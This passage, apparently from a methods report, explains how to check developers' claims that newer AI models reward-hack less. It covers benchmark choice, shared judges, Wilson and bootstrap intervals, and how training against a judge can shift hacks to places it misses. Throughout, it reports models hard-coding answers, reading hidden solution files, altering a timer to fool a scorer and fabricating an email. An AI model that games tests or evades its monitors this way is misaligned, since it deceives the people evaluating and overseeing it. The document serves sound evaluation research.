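As a rough guide, a baseline hack rate between 20% and 80% leaves enough room for a difference to appear. Published results or a trial with a similar model can show whether a task set is likely to fall in that range. If the rate is too low, making the tasks harder to solve honestly usually raises it. Roth and colleagues did this by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle and adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and hack rates rose with difficulty for most models. Thaman linked several steps into one long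 job and found a sharp rise at the fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check.

The opposite adjustment is to close the loopholes. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, an 88% reduction with no change of model. A checker who closes loopholes in a task after testing the baseline but before testing the successor could mistake the effect for an improvement in the model.

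### Why one benchmark does not predict another

Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked more often than Kimi K2.5 in BAITBENCH but less often in TextArena. In BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues measured a hack rate of 69.4% for Sonnet and 20.8% for Kimi. In TextArena, the average rates were 9.5% for Sonnet and 19.0% for Kimi. Kimi's BAITBENCH rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its hack rate was 46.8%, still well below Sonnet's.

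Reductions within one company's line of models are just as uneven. OpenAI has not claimed a reduction from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.4 on TextArena, but Roth and colleagues' results allow the calculation:

| Planted shortcut | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Reduction (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file with the solution | 23.6% | 0% | 100% |
| A bug in the game's code | 40% | 28% | 30% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 26.5% | 2.9% | 89% |
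| A way to edit the opponent's instructions | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 8.5% | 64% |

The average of 64% does not describe any of the four shortcuts well. The samples are small, with only 25 sequences of games per model for the bugs, so the fall from 40% to 28% is a difference of three sequences. The other contrasts are too large to dismiss on that basis. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another.

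Even benchmarks with the same source material can disagree. ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie both use problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest questions. Gabor and colleagues compared ImpossibleBench's impossible versions with nine ambiguous problems of their own, in which the tests reject some valid answers. In ImpossibleBench's fuller harness, GPT-5 hacked about 0% of the time and Sonnet 4 about 5%. On the ambiguous problems, the rates were 44% and 33%. The gap is large, though with only nine problems the exact rates are unreliable. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is valid in some other form than one that is plainly wrong.

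One likely reason for such differences is that a model hacks only if it detects the shortcut, can use it, and favors it over the honest route. A newer model may be better at both spotting shortcuts and doing the work honestly, and the task determines which matters more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible tasks, where greater skill can't produce an honest pass. On EvilGenie's mostly solvable problems, hack rates tended to fall as models solved more of them.

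Measured hack rates can therefore rise or fall across releases. Anthropic describes a consistent reduction over its recent models, but *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that hack rates on five agentic benchmarks generally rose with each release, up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison covers only tasks that every model appeared to pass, so differences in pass rates do not distort the result. However, some setups gave models access to the internet or to a project's version history, which can contain the real fix, and the paper does not treat the trend as a property of the models themselves. The two findings could both be correct, since Anthropic's tasks concentrate on hard-coding and these benchmarks offered other ways to cheat.

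Hacking rates from different benchmarks can't be combined to compare models. Opus 4.5's rate was 0% on Reward Hacking Benchmark and Opus 4.6's was 76.1% on BAITBENCH, but that difference isn't evidence that the newer model hacks more.

### Public, rebuilt or private tasks

A public benchmark is the best choice when other people must be able to repeat the check. It should include the behaviour in the claim, so ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie suit a claim about hard-coding better than TextArena does. Gabor, Roth, Prasad and their colleagues have all released their code. Before relying on Reward Hacking Benchmark, a checker should confirm that its tasks are available, because Gabor and colleagues noted that the code and data for an earlier version were not. The main drawback of public tasks is that a developer may have trained on them, deliberately or by accident.

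A checker who wants to get as close as possible to the published number can rebuild the developer's tasks from its description. Anthropic's impossible tasks are a good candidate. The checker can take small programming jobs with known solutions, write several tests for each, and insert a wrong expected value or remove a dependency, so that the correct solution should fail. Both models then attempt every job in a sandbox, with and without Anthropic's anti-hack prompt.

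For the hack-prone tasks, a checker can copy the developer's selection method as well as the type of problem. This requires a large pool of hard problems and a baseline that is still available, such as Claude Mythos 5.1 for the claim about Mythos 5.2. The checker runs the baseline on the pool and keeps the problems it hacks, then runs both models again from scratch on those problems and on a random sample of the whole pool. The difference between the reductions in hacking on the two sets shows how much the selection exaggerates the improvement. A checker cannot work this out from Anthropic's published figures.

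Private tasks are better for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, or for anyone who suspects the public benchmarks have leaked into training. The most useful ones come from the checker's own recent work. Each needs a confirmed honest solution, and the set should include tasks that are difficult for the newer model, in case it now hacks on harder problems instead. Planting a few shortcuts that software can detect, as Roth and colleagues did, makes the check less dependent on a judge. Someone should still read a sample of transcripts for hacks the planted shortcuts don't cover.

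The same result means different things depending on where the tasks came from:

| Source of tasks | Reduction close to the developer's | Much smaller reduction, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | The improvement extends to at least one design the developer didn't choose. The matching size may be a coincidence | The improvement doesn't extend to this benchmark, unless the baseline's rate was too low or too high to show it |
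| Rebuilt design | The developer's number is plausible, and the details it withheld probably matter little | Either those details matter or the number is too high. Only the original tasks, harness and judge can settle which |
| Private tasks | The improvement reaches the checker's own work, but nobody else can confirm this without the tasks | The upgrade does little for this user. The developer's number may still be correct |

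Anthropic's own revision suggests how much disagreement to expect from a rebuilt design. On the same impossible tasks, the reported reduction in reward hacking for Sonnet 4 changed from 35% to 18% with no added prompt and from 91% to 67% with the anti-hack prompt. An outsider who measured reductions of 20% and 70% would therefore have no grounds for accusing Anthropic of exaggeration.

A reduction far above the developer's number deserves just as much suspicion, because the checker may have chosen tasks on which the baseline hacked especially often. A checker who can run two task sets should make them as different as possible, for example impossible programming problems scored automatically and solvable everyday work scored by a judge. If the two reductions differ, the checker should report both, because their average would describe neither kind of work.

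## Running and scoring the comparison

To compare two models fairly, a checker runs both on the same tasks in the same harness, several times per task, and has one judge label every run without knowing which model produced it. If the hacking rate has fallen from 40% to 20%, about 80 independent runs per model are usually enough to detect a drop, but too few to tell whether the relative reduction is closer to 20% or 70%. The judge's mistakes or a difference in ability between the models can also distort the measured reduction.

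### The procedure

1. Write down the analysis before the first run: the claim, the definition of a hack, the prompts, the denominator, the rules for excluding runs, the statistical method and the number of runs. Give a dated copy to someone else or publish it.
2. Run both models on every task the same number of times, for example five. Start each run in a fresh copy of the environment, with no memory of earlier runs.
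3. Keep every run, including refusals, crashes and time-outs.
4. Remove the model's name from the transcripts and shuffle the two models' runs together.
5. Score all of them with one version of one judge and one set of instructions.
6. Have people review a sample of flagged and unflagged runs from each model. They should not know which model they are reading or what the judge decided.
7. Report the counts, both hack rates, and the reduction with its interval.

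Fresh environments matter because hacking can carry over from one task to the next. Roth and colleagues had three models play sequences of ten Wordle games with access to a hidden solution file and full memory of the earlier games. Once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again, so the ten games in a sequence are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

The rules for handling runs need to be fixed early because they can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A checker must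 also decide how to count runs that crash and runs in which the model attempts a hack and fails, and can easily drift towards the rule that gives the expected answer.

A checker should drop faulty tasks for both models, and should look for them in passing runs as well as failed ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven problematic tasks by reading failed runs. Dropping them raised the time horizons of both that model and GPT-5 by about 28%, so the comparison between the two hardly changed. METR still called the procedure highly biased, because it had looked for faults only in runs that failed.

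### A common harness or each model's own

Running the models in the same harness isolates the model's effect, but it also limits the checker's conclusions to that harness. For example, METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated, but only in METR's own harness.

Customers mostly use models inside products such as Claude Code or Codex, so tests in a product harness better reflect what they will experience. Gabor and colleagues tested three coding agents in their developers' own software and ten models in Inspect, a simple open-source harness. They warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

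A model may not perform its best in a product harness. METR's preliminary tests put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon below one hour in OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's own, although the task sets were not identical. A harness that makes tasks harder to complete honestly also gives a model more occasions to cheat. If it hinders only one of the two models, it will distort the measured reduction in reward hacking.

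Evaluators should use a common harness for the main result, then rerun a subset of the tasks in the product harness, with both models on the same version of the product. Running an old model in today's Claude Code keeps the software constant, though customers did not have that combination when the model was new.

### Matching reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before they answer, and this setting may affect hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget raised the rate of exploits slightly. Training models to reason had a much clearer effect, raising the rate by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open-source models. A checker who runs the baseline with reasoning turned off and the successor with it turned on is therefore testing the change of model and the change of setting together.

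Effort can't be matched exactly across models, because one model's "high" setting may not mean the same as another's. Token counts are no better as a common scale, and METR warns that comparing token totals directly between models can mislead. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had allowed any model until then, partly because a difference in OpenAI's interface made the harness use more tokens per action.

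A checker can give both models a token limit that they rarely reach. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly from tokens beyond 5 million. The developer's published reasoning setting is best for reproducing its number, and the default setting is best for predicting what users will get. Running a subset of tasks at the lowest and highest settings then shows whether reasoning effort could explain the reduction in hacking. If the successor at its highest setting still hacks less than the baseline at its lowest, effort probably can't explain the reduction.

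### An interval for the reduction

Each hack rate should have a margin of error. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and rare events. For a rate p measured in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width when a model never hacks in testing, even though a few clean runs can't prove that it never would. By contrast, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 3.85% for GPT-6 Astra, which had no violations on 96 tasks in one of that paper's comparisons.

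The reduction needs its own interval, which is easiest to calculate from the logarithm of the ratio. If the baseline hacks in h₁ of n₁ runs and the successor in h₂ of n₂:

ratio = (h₂ ÷ n₂) ÷ (h₁ ÷ n₁)

standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/h₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/h₂ − 1/n₂)

95% interval for the ratio = exp(ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × standard error)

Suppose the baseline hacks in 32 of 80 runs and the successor in 16 of 80. The ratio is 0.5 and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.26, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.30 to 0.84, a reduction of between 16% and 70%. This is good evidence that hacking fell, but it is compatible with a claimed reduction of either 20% or 67%. With 550 runs per model and the same rates, the interval for the reduction would narrow to between 39% and 59%, which would rule out a 67% reduction on those tasks.

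If either model has no hacks, the formula divides by zero, so the checker should report the two rates with their Wilson intervals instead of a 100% reduction.

### Resampling by task

The formula also assumes that every run is independent. Repeated runs on one task are not, because a task with an obvious shortcut tends to provoke hacking every time. The remedy is to treat the task as the unit and resample whole tasks, a method called a cluster bootstrap:

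1. Draw tasks at random from the set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, include all of both models' runs.
3. Calculate the two hack rates and the reduction.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the reductions is the interval.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make the interval for the reduction much too narrow. As an extreme example, suppose both models attempt 20 tasks ten times each. The baseline hacks eight of the tasks every time and the rest never, and the successor hacks four of those eight every time. The rates are 40% and 20%, a relative reduction of 50%. If the checker treats the 200 runs per model as independent, the interval for that reduction is 31% to 64%. Resampling by task gives about 14% to 86%, because only eight tasks provide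 any information about the difference.

Keeping both models' runs together in step 2 preserves the benefit of testing them on the same tasks. An unusually tempting set of tasks raises both hack rates, and much of that effect cancels in the ratio. METR similarly notes that the uncertainty in any one of its time horizon measurements is large but highly correlated between models, because much of it comes from the choice of tasks.

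### How many runs to plan for

A checker can estimate the number of independent runs per model in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected hack rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the power.

| Baseline's rate | Successor's rate | Reduction | Runs per model |
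|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 50% | about 80 |
| 40% | 30% | 25% | about 350 |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | about 2,300 |

A checker who runs each task several times needs more runs in total. A common rule is to multiply the number of independent runs needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs on the same task. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement triples, so 80 runs become 240, spread over 48 tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks usually offsets some of this increase. If the budget is fixed, adding tasks helps more than adding runs per task, although a few runs per task still help show whether a model hacks a task always or only sometimes.

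### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge has a false-positive rate, the share of honest runs that it flags, and a false-negative rate, the share of hacks that it misses. The rate it reports is a mixture of real hacks and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

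Gabor and colleagues report that METR found a false-positive rate of 4.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.7% for a judge based on GPT-5. As an illustration, these error rates can be used to correct the rates that Anthropic's own judge found on the hack-prone tasks, which were 44% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 9% for Claude Opus 4. The corrected figures are not estimates for those models, because Anthropic's judge may make different errors.

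| Assumption about the judge | Baseline | Successor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 44% | 9% | 80% |
| METR's error rates for both models | 50.1% | 5.6% | 89% |
| The same, but it catches only 40% of the successor's hacks | 50.1% | 12.4% | 75% |

If METR's error rates are used for both models, the judge's misses cancel out. But false alarms would produce roughly 4.6 of the successor's 9 percentage points, so the true reduction is larger than the observed one. When the successor's rate is this low, the corrected reduction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. A rate of 2% would give a reduction of 83%, and one of 7% would give 95%. If the false-positive rate exceeds the observed rate, the formula gives a negative number, which usually means the checker measured the judge's errors on tasks unlike the ones in the comparison.

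The misses no longer cancel if the judge catches a smaller share of the successor's hacks than of the baseline's, as a judge tuned on the baseline's hacks might. Judges are also better at detecting some kinds of hack than others. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the four stronger models were almost perfect at spotting reward tampering and did worst on a small set of cases in which a model exploited its environment. A successor that had switched from reward tampering to exploiting its environment would therefore look better than it was. Unequal detection can easily change the size of a measured reduction, but it would have to be severe to produce an 80% reduction when there was none. In the example above, the judge would have to catch as little as about 13% of the successor's hacks.

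### Why both models need the same judge

Changing the judge between models can by itself produce an apparent reduction. *RH-Detect* reports false-positive rates of 2.2% for a Gemini judge and 3.5% for a Qwen judge, but 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano at the same threshold. At that rate, GPT-5 Nano would flag about a third of the runs from a model that never hacks.

Even a small difference between judges' false-positive rates matters when hacking is rare. Suppose two models both hack in 5% of runs and every judge misses 16.7% of hacks. A judge with a false-positive rate of 4.6% would flag 8.5% of the baseline's runs, and one with a rate of 2.2% would flag 6.3% of the successor's. The checker would see a 27% reduction where none exists. Updating the judge between measurements can have the same effect. If the original judge is no longer available, the checker should rescore both models' saved transcripts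 with the same new judge.

The judge should also see the same kind of evidence for each model. Some services expose a model's full reasoning and others hide it, so a judge might read the baseline's plan to cheat but see only the successor's actions. The simplest solution is to remove the reasoning from both sets of transcripts. METR (2025) found that removing it made little difference to detecting reward hacking, since the hack is normally visible in the code. However, few of METR's hacking transcripts had reasoning to remove.

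### Checking the judge by hand

Human review of the flagged runs removes false alarms, which can be a large share of the flags. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's judge flagged 27 of 385 runs and METR's staff confirmed 14, which lowered the measured hack rate from 7.0% to 3.6%. The same judge had caught 95% of known hacks by other models, but METR did not know how many it missed in this evaluation.

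Finding missed hacks requires reading unflagged runs, and a small sample can't rule out a substantial number of them. If a reviewer reads 100 unflagged runs and finds no hacks, the upper end of the Wilson interval is still 3.7%. For a successor with 9% of its runs flagged, undetected hacks could then make up as much as another 3.4% of all runs. Missed hacks can also be blatant. METR describes a run in which an agent was supposed to make a program faster but instead altered the clock, so that the scorer recorded a thousandth of the real time. A judge based on o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 out of 10 for cheating, with a comment praising its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

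A checker can also test a judge on transcripts that other people have labelled. The obvious source is METR's MALT dataset, which has 7,179 public runs and published instructions for the judge. The best judge caught 87% of the reward hacks in the reviewed part of the full dataset, at a false-positive rate of 5%. But the full dataset has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. Over 40 of them are from o3, and METR's summary lists none from Claude Sonnet 3.7. A good score on MALT is therefore weak evidence that a judge can detect Sonnet 3.7's hacks, so a checker with access to that baseline model should also label some of its runs.

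A judge can agree with a human reviewer on most episodes and still give a biased rate. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a person labelled whether a model's reasoning was deceptive in 150 randomly chosen episodes, without seeing the judges' answers. GPT-5.5 agreed with the person 87.3% of the time, but it labelled 35.4% of all 491 episodes deceptive, compared with the person's 24.0% of the sample. These labels were for deception, not hacking, but the same problem can arise when judging hacking. The checker should therefore publish the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each model, instead of a single agreement figure.

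### Judges compared with hidden tests

Hidden tests, like other fixed rules, apply the same criteria to every run, and they use almost no resources. But they only detect a hack if it makes the program give a wrong answer, and many hacks don't.

Correctness tests can miss reward hacks. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that on GSO, a benchmark that asks models to speed up existing software, up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the tests did not catch. Gabor and colleagues saw a milder version in their programming problems, where three of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions used a heuristic that happened to pass both the visible and the hidden tests but did not solve the problem in general.

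Hidden tests also flag some honest solutions. In every such case that Gabor and colleagues found, the solution failed only one hidden test. Requiring two failures to flag a solution would have removed those false alarms, but it might have missed some real hacks.

In the same study, human reviewers found few errors by the better judges on well-specified problems. They found none by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.5, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases of hacking or similar misbehaviour, and the reviewers did not read every unflagged solution.

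It makes sense to use both methods and report their results separately. The judge should read every run, including those that failed the visible tests. The runs where the two methods disagree are the most useful to review by hand.

### A more capable model has fewer occasions to hack

Greater ability alone can lower a hack rate. Suppose a baseline model can't solve 60% of the tasks, its successor can't solve 30%, and each hacks half of the tasks it can't solve. The hack rate falls from 30% to 15%. Users benefit from this real 50% reduction on these tasks, but the successor is just as likely as the baseline to cheat when it gets stuck, so its hack rate could return to 30% on harder tasks.

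Reporting how often each model succeeds without hacking helps to separate the two explanations. Roth and colleagues publish a hack-free win rate, the share of games that a model wins among those in which it did not hack. The rates for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.4 were almost the same, at 52.6% and 52.3%, so greater skill is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's much lower hack rate. The measure is imperfect because a model may hack mainly in hard games, leaving mostly easy ones in the calculation.

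A cleaner test is to run both models on a version of each task with the shortcut removed, to see which tasks each model can solve honestly. The checker can then compare hack rates on the original versions of the tasks that neither model can solve. Impossible tasks serve the same purpose with less work, but a model may behave differently on a task it finds difficult than on one that contradicts itself.

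### Violation rates across recent releases

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, by researchers at Scale AI, is the largest published comparison of hacking across model generations. It covers only passing runs, 3,810 in total across five benchmarks. One AI judge labelled each run, a second tried to overturn the label, and a third model settled disagreements. The judges could call a pass a violation only if they had evidence of a specific exploit, of intent, and of an effect on the grade.

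The researchers matched tasks within each developer's line of models, counting only those that the models had passed. The biggest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software projects:

| Developer | Earlier model | Next model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 12 of 49 (24%) | Fable 5: 36 of 49 (73%) | Fable 5.1: 4 of 36 (11%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Codex: 2 of 104 (2%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 71 of 104 (68%) | GPT-6 Astra: 0 of 96 (0%) |

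Reward hacking rates generally rose before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but on some benchmarks they stayed close to zero throughout. Fable 5 had violations on 25 tasks that Opus 4.7 had passed without any, and the reverse was true of only one task, so the rise did not come from newer models repeating the same hacks more often.

The latest models have smaller denominators because they passed fewer tasks. Fable 5 passed 13 matched tasks that Fable 5.1 failed, and it cheated on 12 of them. If a model stops cheating on a task it can't solve, it fails the task, and the task drops out of the count. But this effect explains little of the fall in the cheating rate. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four, a reduction of 83%, compared with 85% using the table's figures.

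Differences in setup are a more serious problem. Most of the fall came from models copying the real fix from a project's version history less often, but the models may not have had equal access to that history. The researchers therefore do not attribute the fall to better alignment. They also used different harnesses for the two developers' models on SWE-Bench Pro, so the rows can't be compared directly.

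The number of attempts per task also varied, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt cheated. On a benchmark of test-writing tasks, Fable 5 had three attempts per task and violations on 5 of 50 tasks, while Fable 5.1 had one attempt per task and violations on 1 of 50. The share of tasks with violations fell by 80%, from 10% to 2%. But if Fable 5's attempts all passed and were independent, its 10% rate over three attempts corresponds to about 3.5% per attempt, and the reduction per attempt is only about 42%. With so few violations, it is uncertain whether the rate per attempt fell at all.

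### How the denominator can reverse a trend

On Terminal-Bench, another of the five benchmarks, whether hacking fell or rose from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 depends on which tasks are counted. Among all the tasks that each model passed, violations fell from 3 of 84 to 2 of 74. On the matched tasks, they rose from 1 of 67 to 2 of 67. These counts are far too small to show a trend in either direction, but the same reversal can happen with large samples.

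In this invented example, each model has 1,000 runs:

| Outcome | Baseline | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 400 | 700 |
| Pass by hacking | 200 | 120 |
| Attempted hack, but failed | 100 | 90 |
| Honest failure | 300 | 90 |

The successor solves far more tasks honestly and hacks less often overall. Whether its hack rate fell depends on the denominator:

| Hacks as a share of | Baseline | Successor | Change |
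|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 30% | 21% | 30% lower |
| Passing runs | 33% | 15% | 56% lower |
| Failed runs | 25% | 50% | 100% higher |
| Runs without an honest pass | 50% | 70% | 40% higher |

From these runs, a developer could truthfully report a 56% reduction in hacking even though the hacking rate doubled among runs without an honest pass. Hacking as a share of all runs is the best headline figure, because the checker sets that denominator and the models' success rates can't change it. The share among runs without an honest pass belongs next to it. In this example, a customer would learn from that second figure that the successor cheats more readily when it can't do the job, which matters most to customers who plan to give the new model harder work.

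## Finding out whether the evaluation shaped the training

A fair comparison can show that a newer model hacks less on a set of tasks, but not why. Training may have made the model less likely to cheat in general, or only on tasks like those the developer was measuring. Anthropic ran the evaluations behind the 67% and 69% figures throughout training, and four of the six rates come from training problems or training environments. It has not said whether the models trained on the exact problems it scored. Outsiders can look for signs that the improvement is limited to similar tasks by running both models on new ones, if the earlier model is still available.

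### Six degrees of influence

The table lists the ways an evaluation can influence training, roughly from weakest to strongest. Several can apply at once. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved partway through training, and the training distribution is the pool the developer draws training tasks from.

| What the developer does with the evaluation | What a reduction then means |
|---|---|
| Runs it once, on the finished model | The successor hacks less on tasks of this kind, and the result cannot have influenced the training |
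| Watches it during training | The successor hacks less on these tasks, but the developer may have fixed mainly the hacks that the evaluation detects |
| Uses it to choose between checkpoints | The reduction is probably too large, because the chosen checkpoint may have been lucky |
| Uses its judge to reward or penalise the model in training | The successor hacks less, or hacks in ways the judge misses |
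| Takes its tasks from the training distribution | The successor hacks less on a familiar kind of task. Other kinds remain untested |
| Trains the model on the scored tasks | The successor may only have learned these tasks, so the reduction is weak evidence about any others |

Monitoring a hack rate affects a model only through what the developer's staff do in response. If they adjust the training whenever the rate rises and leave it alone when the rate is low, they will fix the hacks they can see and may overlook the rest.

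Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured hack rate adds a statistical error that exaggerates the reduction. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true hack rate of 20%, and the developer tests each with 100 independent runs. By chance, the lowest measured rate will be about 14%. If the earlier model's rate is 40%, the developer would report a 65% reduction when the true one is 50%. Testing the chosen checkpoint again with new runs on the same tasks removes this error, but the developer may still have chosen a checkpoint that hacks less on those tasks than on others.

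Training against the judge can cause a larger distortion. In this invented example, the judge catches 90% of hard-coding but only 10% of subtler hacks:

| | Baseline | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with hard-coding | 30% | 5% |
| Runs with subtler hacks | 10% | 20% |
| True hack rate | 40% | 25% |
| Rate the judge reports | 28% | 6.5% |

The judge's figures show a 77% reduction, but the true reduction is 38%. The successor learned to avoid what the judge penalised, and part of its hacking moved to places the judge rarely checks. A checker can detect this with a different judge or human reviewers, but rerunning the developer's judge would repeat the error.

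Training on the scored tasks affects a hack rate differently from an ordinary test score. A model that has learned an honest solution to a problem can solve it without cheating, so its hack rate on that problem falls even if it is still just as likely to cheat when stuck on an unfamiliar one.

### Where the Claude 4 evaluations fall

Anthropic developed its hacking evaluations after Sonnet 3.7 turned out to game tasks much more than the model before it. It ran them throughout the training of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an "early warning system", so it was at least monitoring the results of all these evaluations during training.

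It is harder to tell whether the judge was used in training. While training the new models, Anthropic repeatedly improved the classifiers it used to monitor them, and it scored the hack-prone tasks by running "our monitors" on the solutions. The classifiers used for scoring were therefore the same as those used for monitoring, or closely related to them. Anthropic also made the reward signal harder to game, but it does not say whether a classifier's output was part of that signal. If it was, the models were trained against classifiers similar to the ones that scored them.

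Opus 4's results on the hack-prone tasks are not good evidence that the models had learned to evade the judge. The judge measured a much larger reduction in hacking than the hidden tests did, which seems to fit that explanation. But on the revised tasks that Anthropic used four months later, the hidden tests measured the larger reduction.

Anthropic measured two of the rates on hack-prone problems picked from its training distribution and two more in its training environments. These four rates make up about 44% of the weight in the headline reduction. Anthropic generated the impossible tasks separately, and on those alone the corrected reductions are still 56% for Opus 4 and 63% for Sonnet 4. Most of the claimed improvement therefore does not depend on tasks from the training distribution, although Anthropic monitored the impossible tasks during training too.

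Anthropic closed loopholes in its training environments while it was training the new models, and does not say whether it measured Sonnet 3.7's rates in the two environments before or after those changes. If it measured them before, part of the fall may be due to changes in the environments instead of the models.

Anthropic does not say in its chapter on reward hacking whether it trained the models on any of the hack-prone problems used for scoring, or whether hack rates influenced its choice of the final checkpoint. It tested several checkpoints for dangerous capabilities and says that published results come from the final models unless it states otherwise, but neither fact shows how it chose those models.

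### A sharper contrast in later models

The source of the tasks made a bigger difference in the next comparison. These are Anthropic's rates for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on the revised evaluations:

| Evaluation | Source of the tasks | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Reduction (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, judge | Training distribution | 14% | 1% | 93% |
| Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | Training distribution | 5% | 1% | 80% |
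| Training environment | Training | 13% | 2% | 85% |
| Impossible tasks, no added prompt | Generated separately | 70% | 53% | 24% |
| Impossible tasks, anti-hack prompt | Generated separately | 28% | 20% | 29% |

Hacking fell by at least 80% on every measure that came from training and by less than 30% on the others. Training that reduced hacking mainly on familiar tasks would produce this pattern. But greater ability would produce a similar one, because a more capable model can solve more of the hack-prone tasks honestly but still cannot solve impossible ones. Anthropic also picked some of the hack-prone tasks because Sonnet 4 hacked them, which exaggerates the reduction there. A checker cannot tell these explanations apart using the published rates.

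Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, showed the same contrast. Anthropic measured a hack rate of 0% on the hack-prone tasks with both scorers. On the impossible tasks, the rate was 40% without the anti-hack prompt, about a quarter lower than Sonnet 4.5's. With the prompt, it was 28%, higher than Sonnet 4.5's 20%.

Anthropic also gave Sonnet 4.6 a newer test, in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface and the intended solution is impossible. By default, the model was substantially more likely than its predecessors to use an unapproved workaround. For example, when Anthropic asked it to forward a missing email, it sometimes made up the email and sent it. Instructing the model not to use such workarounds worked well. A reader who saw only the results from the hack-prone tasks would have concluded that Sonnet 4.6 had stopped hacking.

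### What Anthropic's 2026 cards disclose

Anthropic still tests its models during training, and it ran its alignment tests continuously through the later stages of training for both Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its statements about overlap between evaluations and training have become clearer, but they usually concern an evaluation's design rather than its individual tasks.

The broadest statement is in the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic says it aims to minimise overlap between its alignment evaluations and its training. It says that, except where marked, none of these evaluations use the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as the training, and that many cover behaviour the training does not directly target. *Reward Hacking*, the online summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, similarly describes that model's hacking evaluations as separate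 from the training environments.

The main cheating rates for Mythos 5.1 come from the training itself. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read samples of training episodes and look for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large family of programming environments, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes. The rate for earlier models, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, was between 0.12% and 0.44%, so the reduction is between 50% and 86%, depending on which model is the baseline.

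Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating and differed much less between models. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent baselines, Anthropic's judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 having the lowest rate. Closing a loophole can reduce rewarded cheating without changing the model's behaviour, so attempts are better evidence of how inclined a model is to cheat. Anthropic warns that some of the differences may arise because each model trained on a different mix of environments.

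Anthropic sometimes discloses whether a model trained on the items used to test it. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states that the 110 browser environments in one security test are "never seen during training". In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, it first reported that the model had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. In a correction on November 24, 2025, Anthropic said that the model had also trained on the public test set, and it replaced a chart of scores on that set with results from a set the model had not trained on. The correction shows why a general assurance is not enough, since the original statement was wrong about which puzzles were in the training.

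Anthropic also states, in a footnote to the Sonnet 4.6 card, that it did not consider the content of the reasoning when rewarding this model or its other recent models in training. Training did not directly penalise the model for writing down a plan to cheat, so such plans are more likely to stay visible. A checker who suspects that a model has learned to hide hacks from a judge should read the model's reasoning where a service exposes it.

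### Why developers watch hack rates during training

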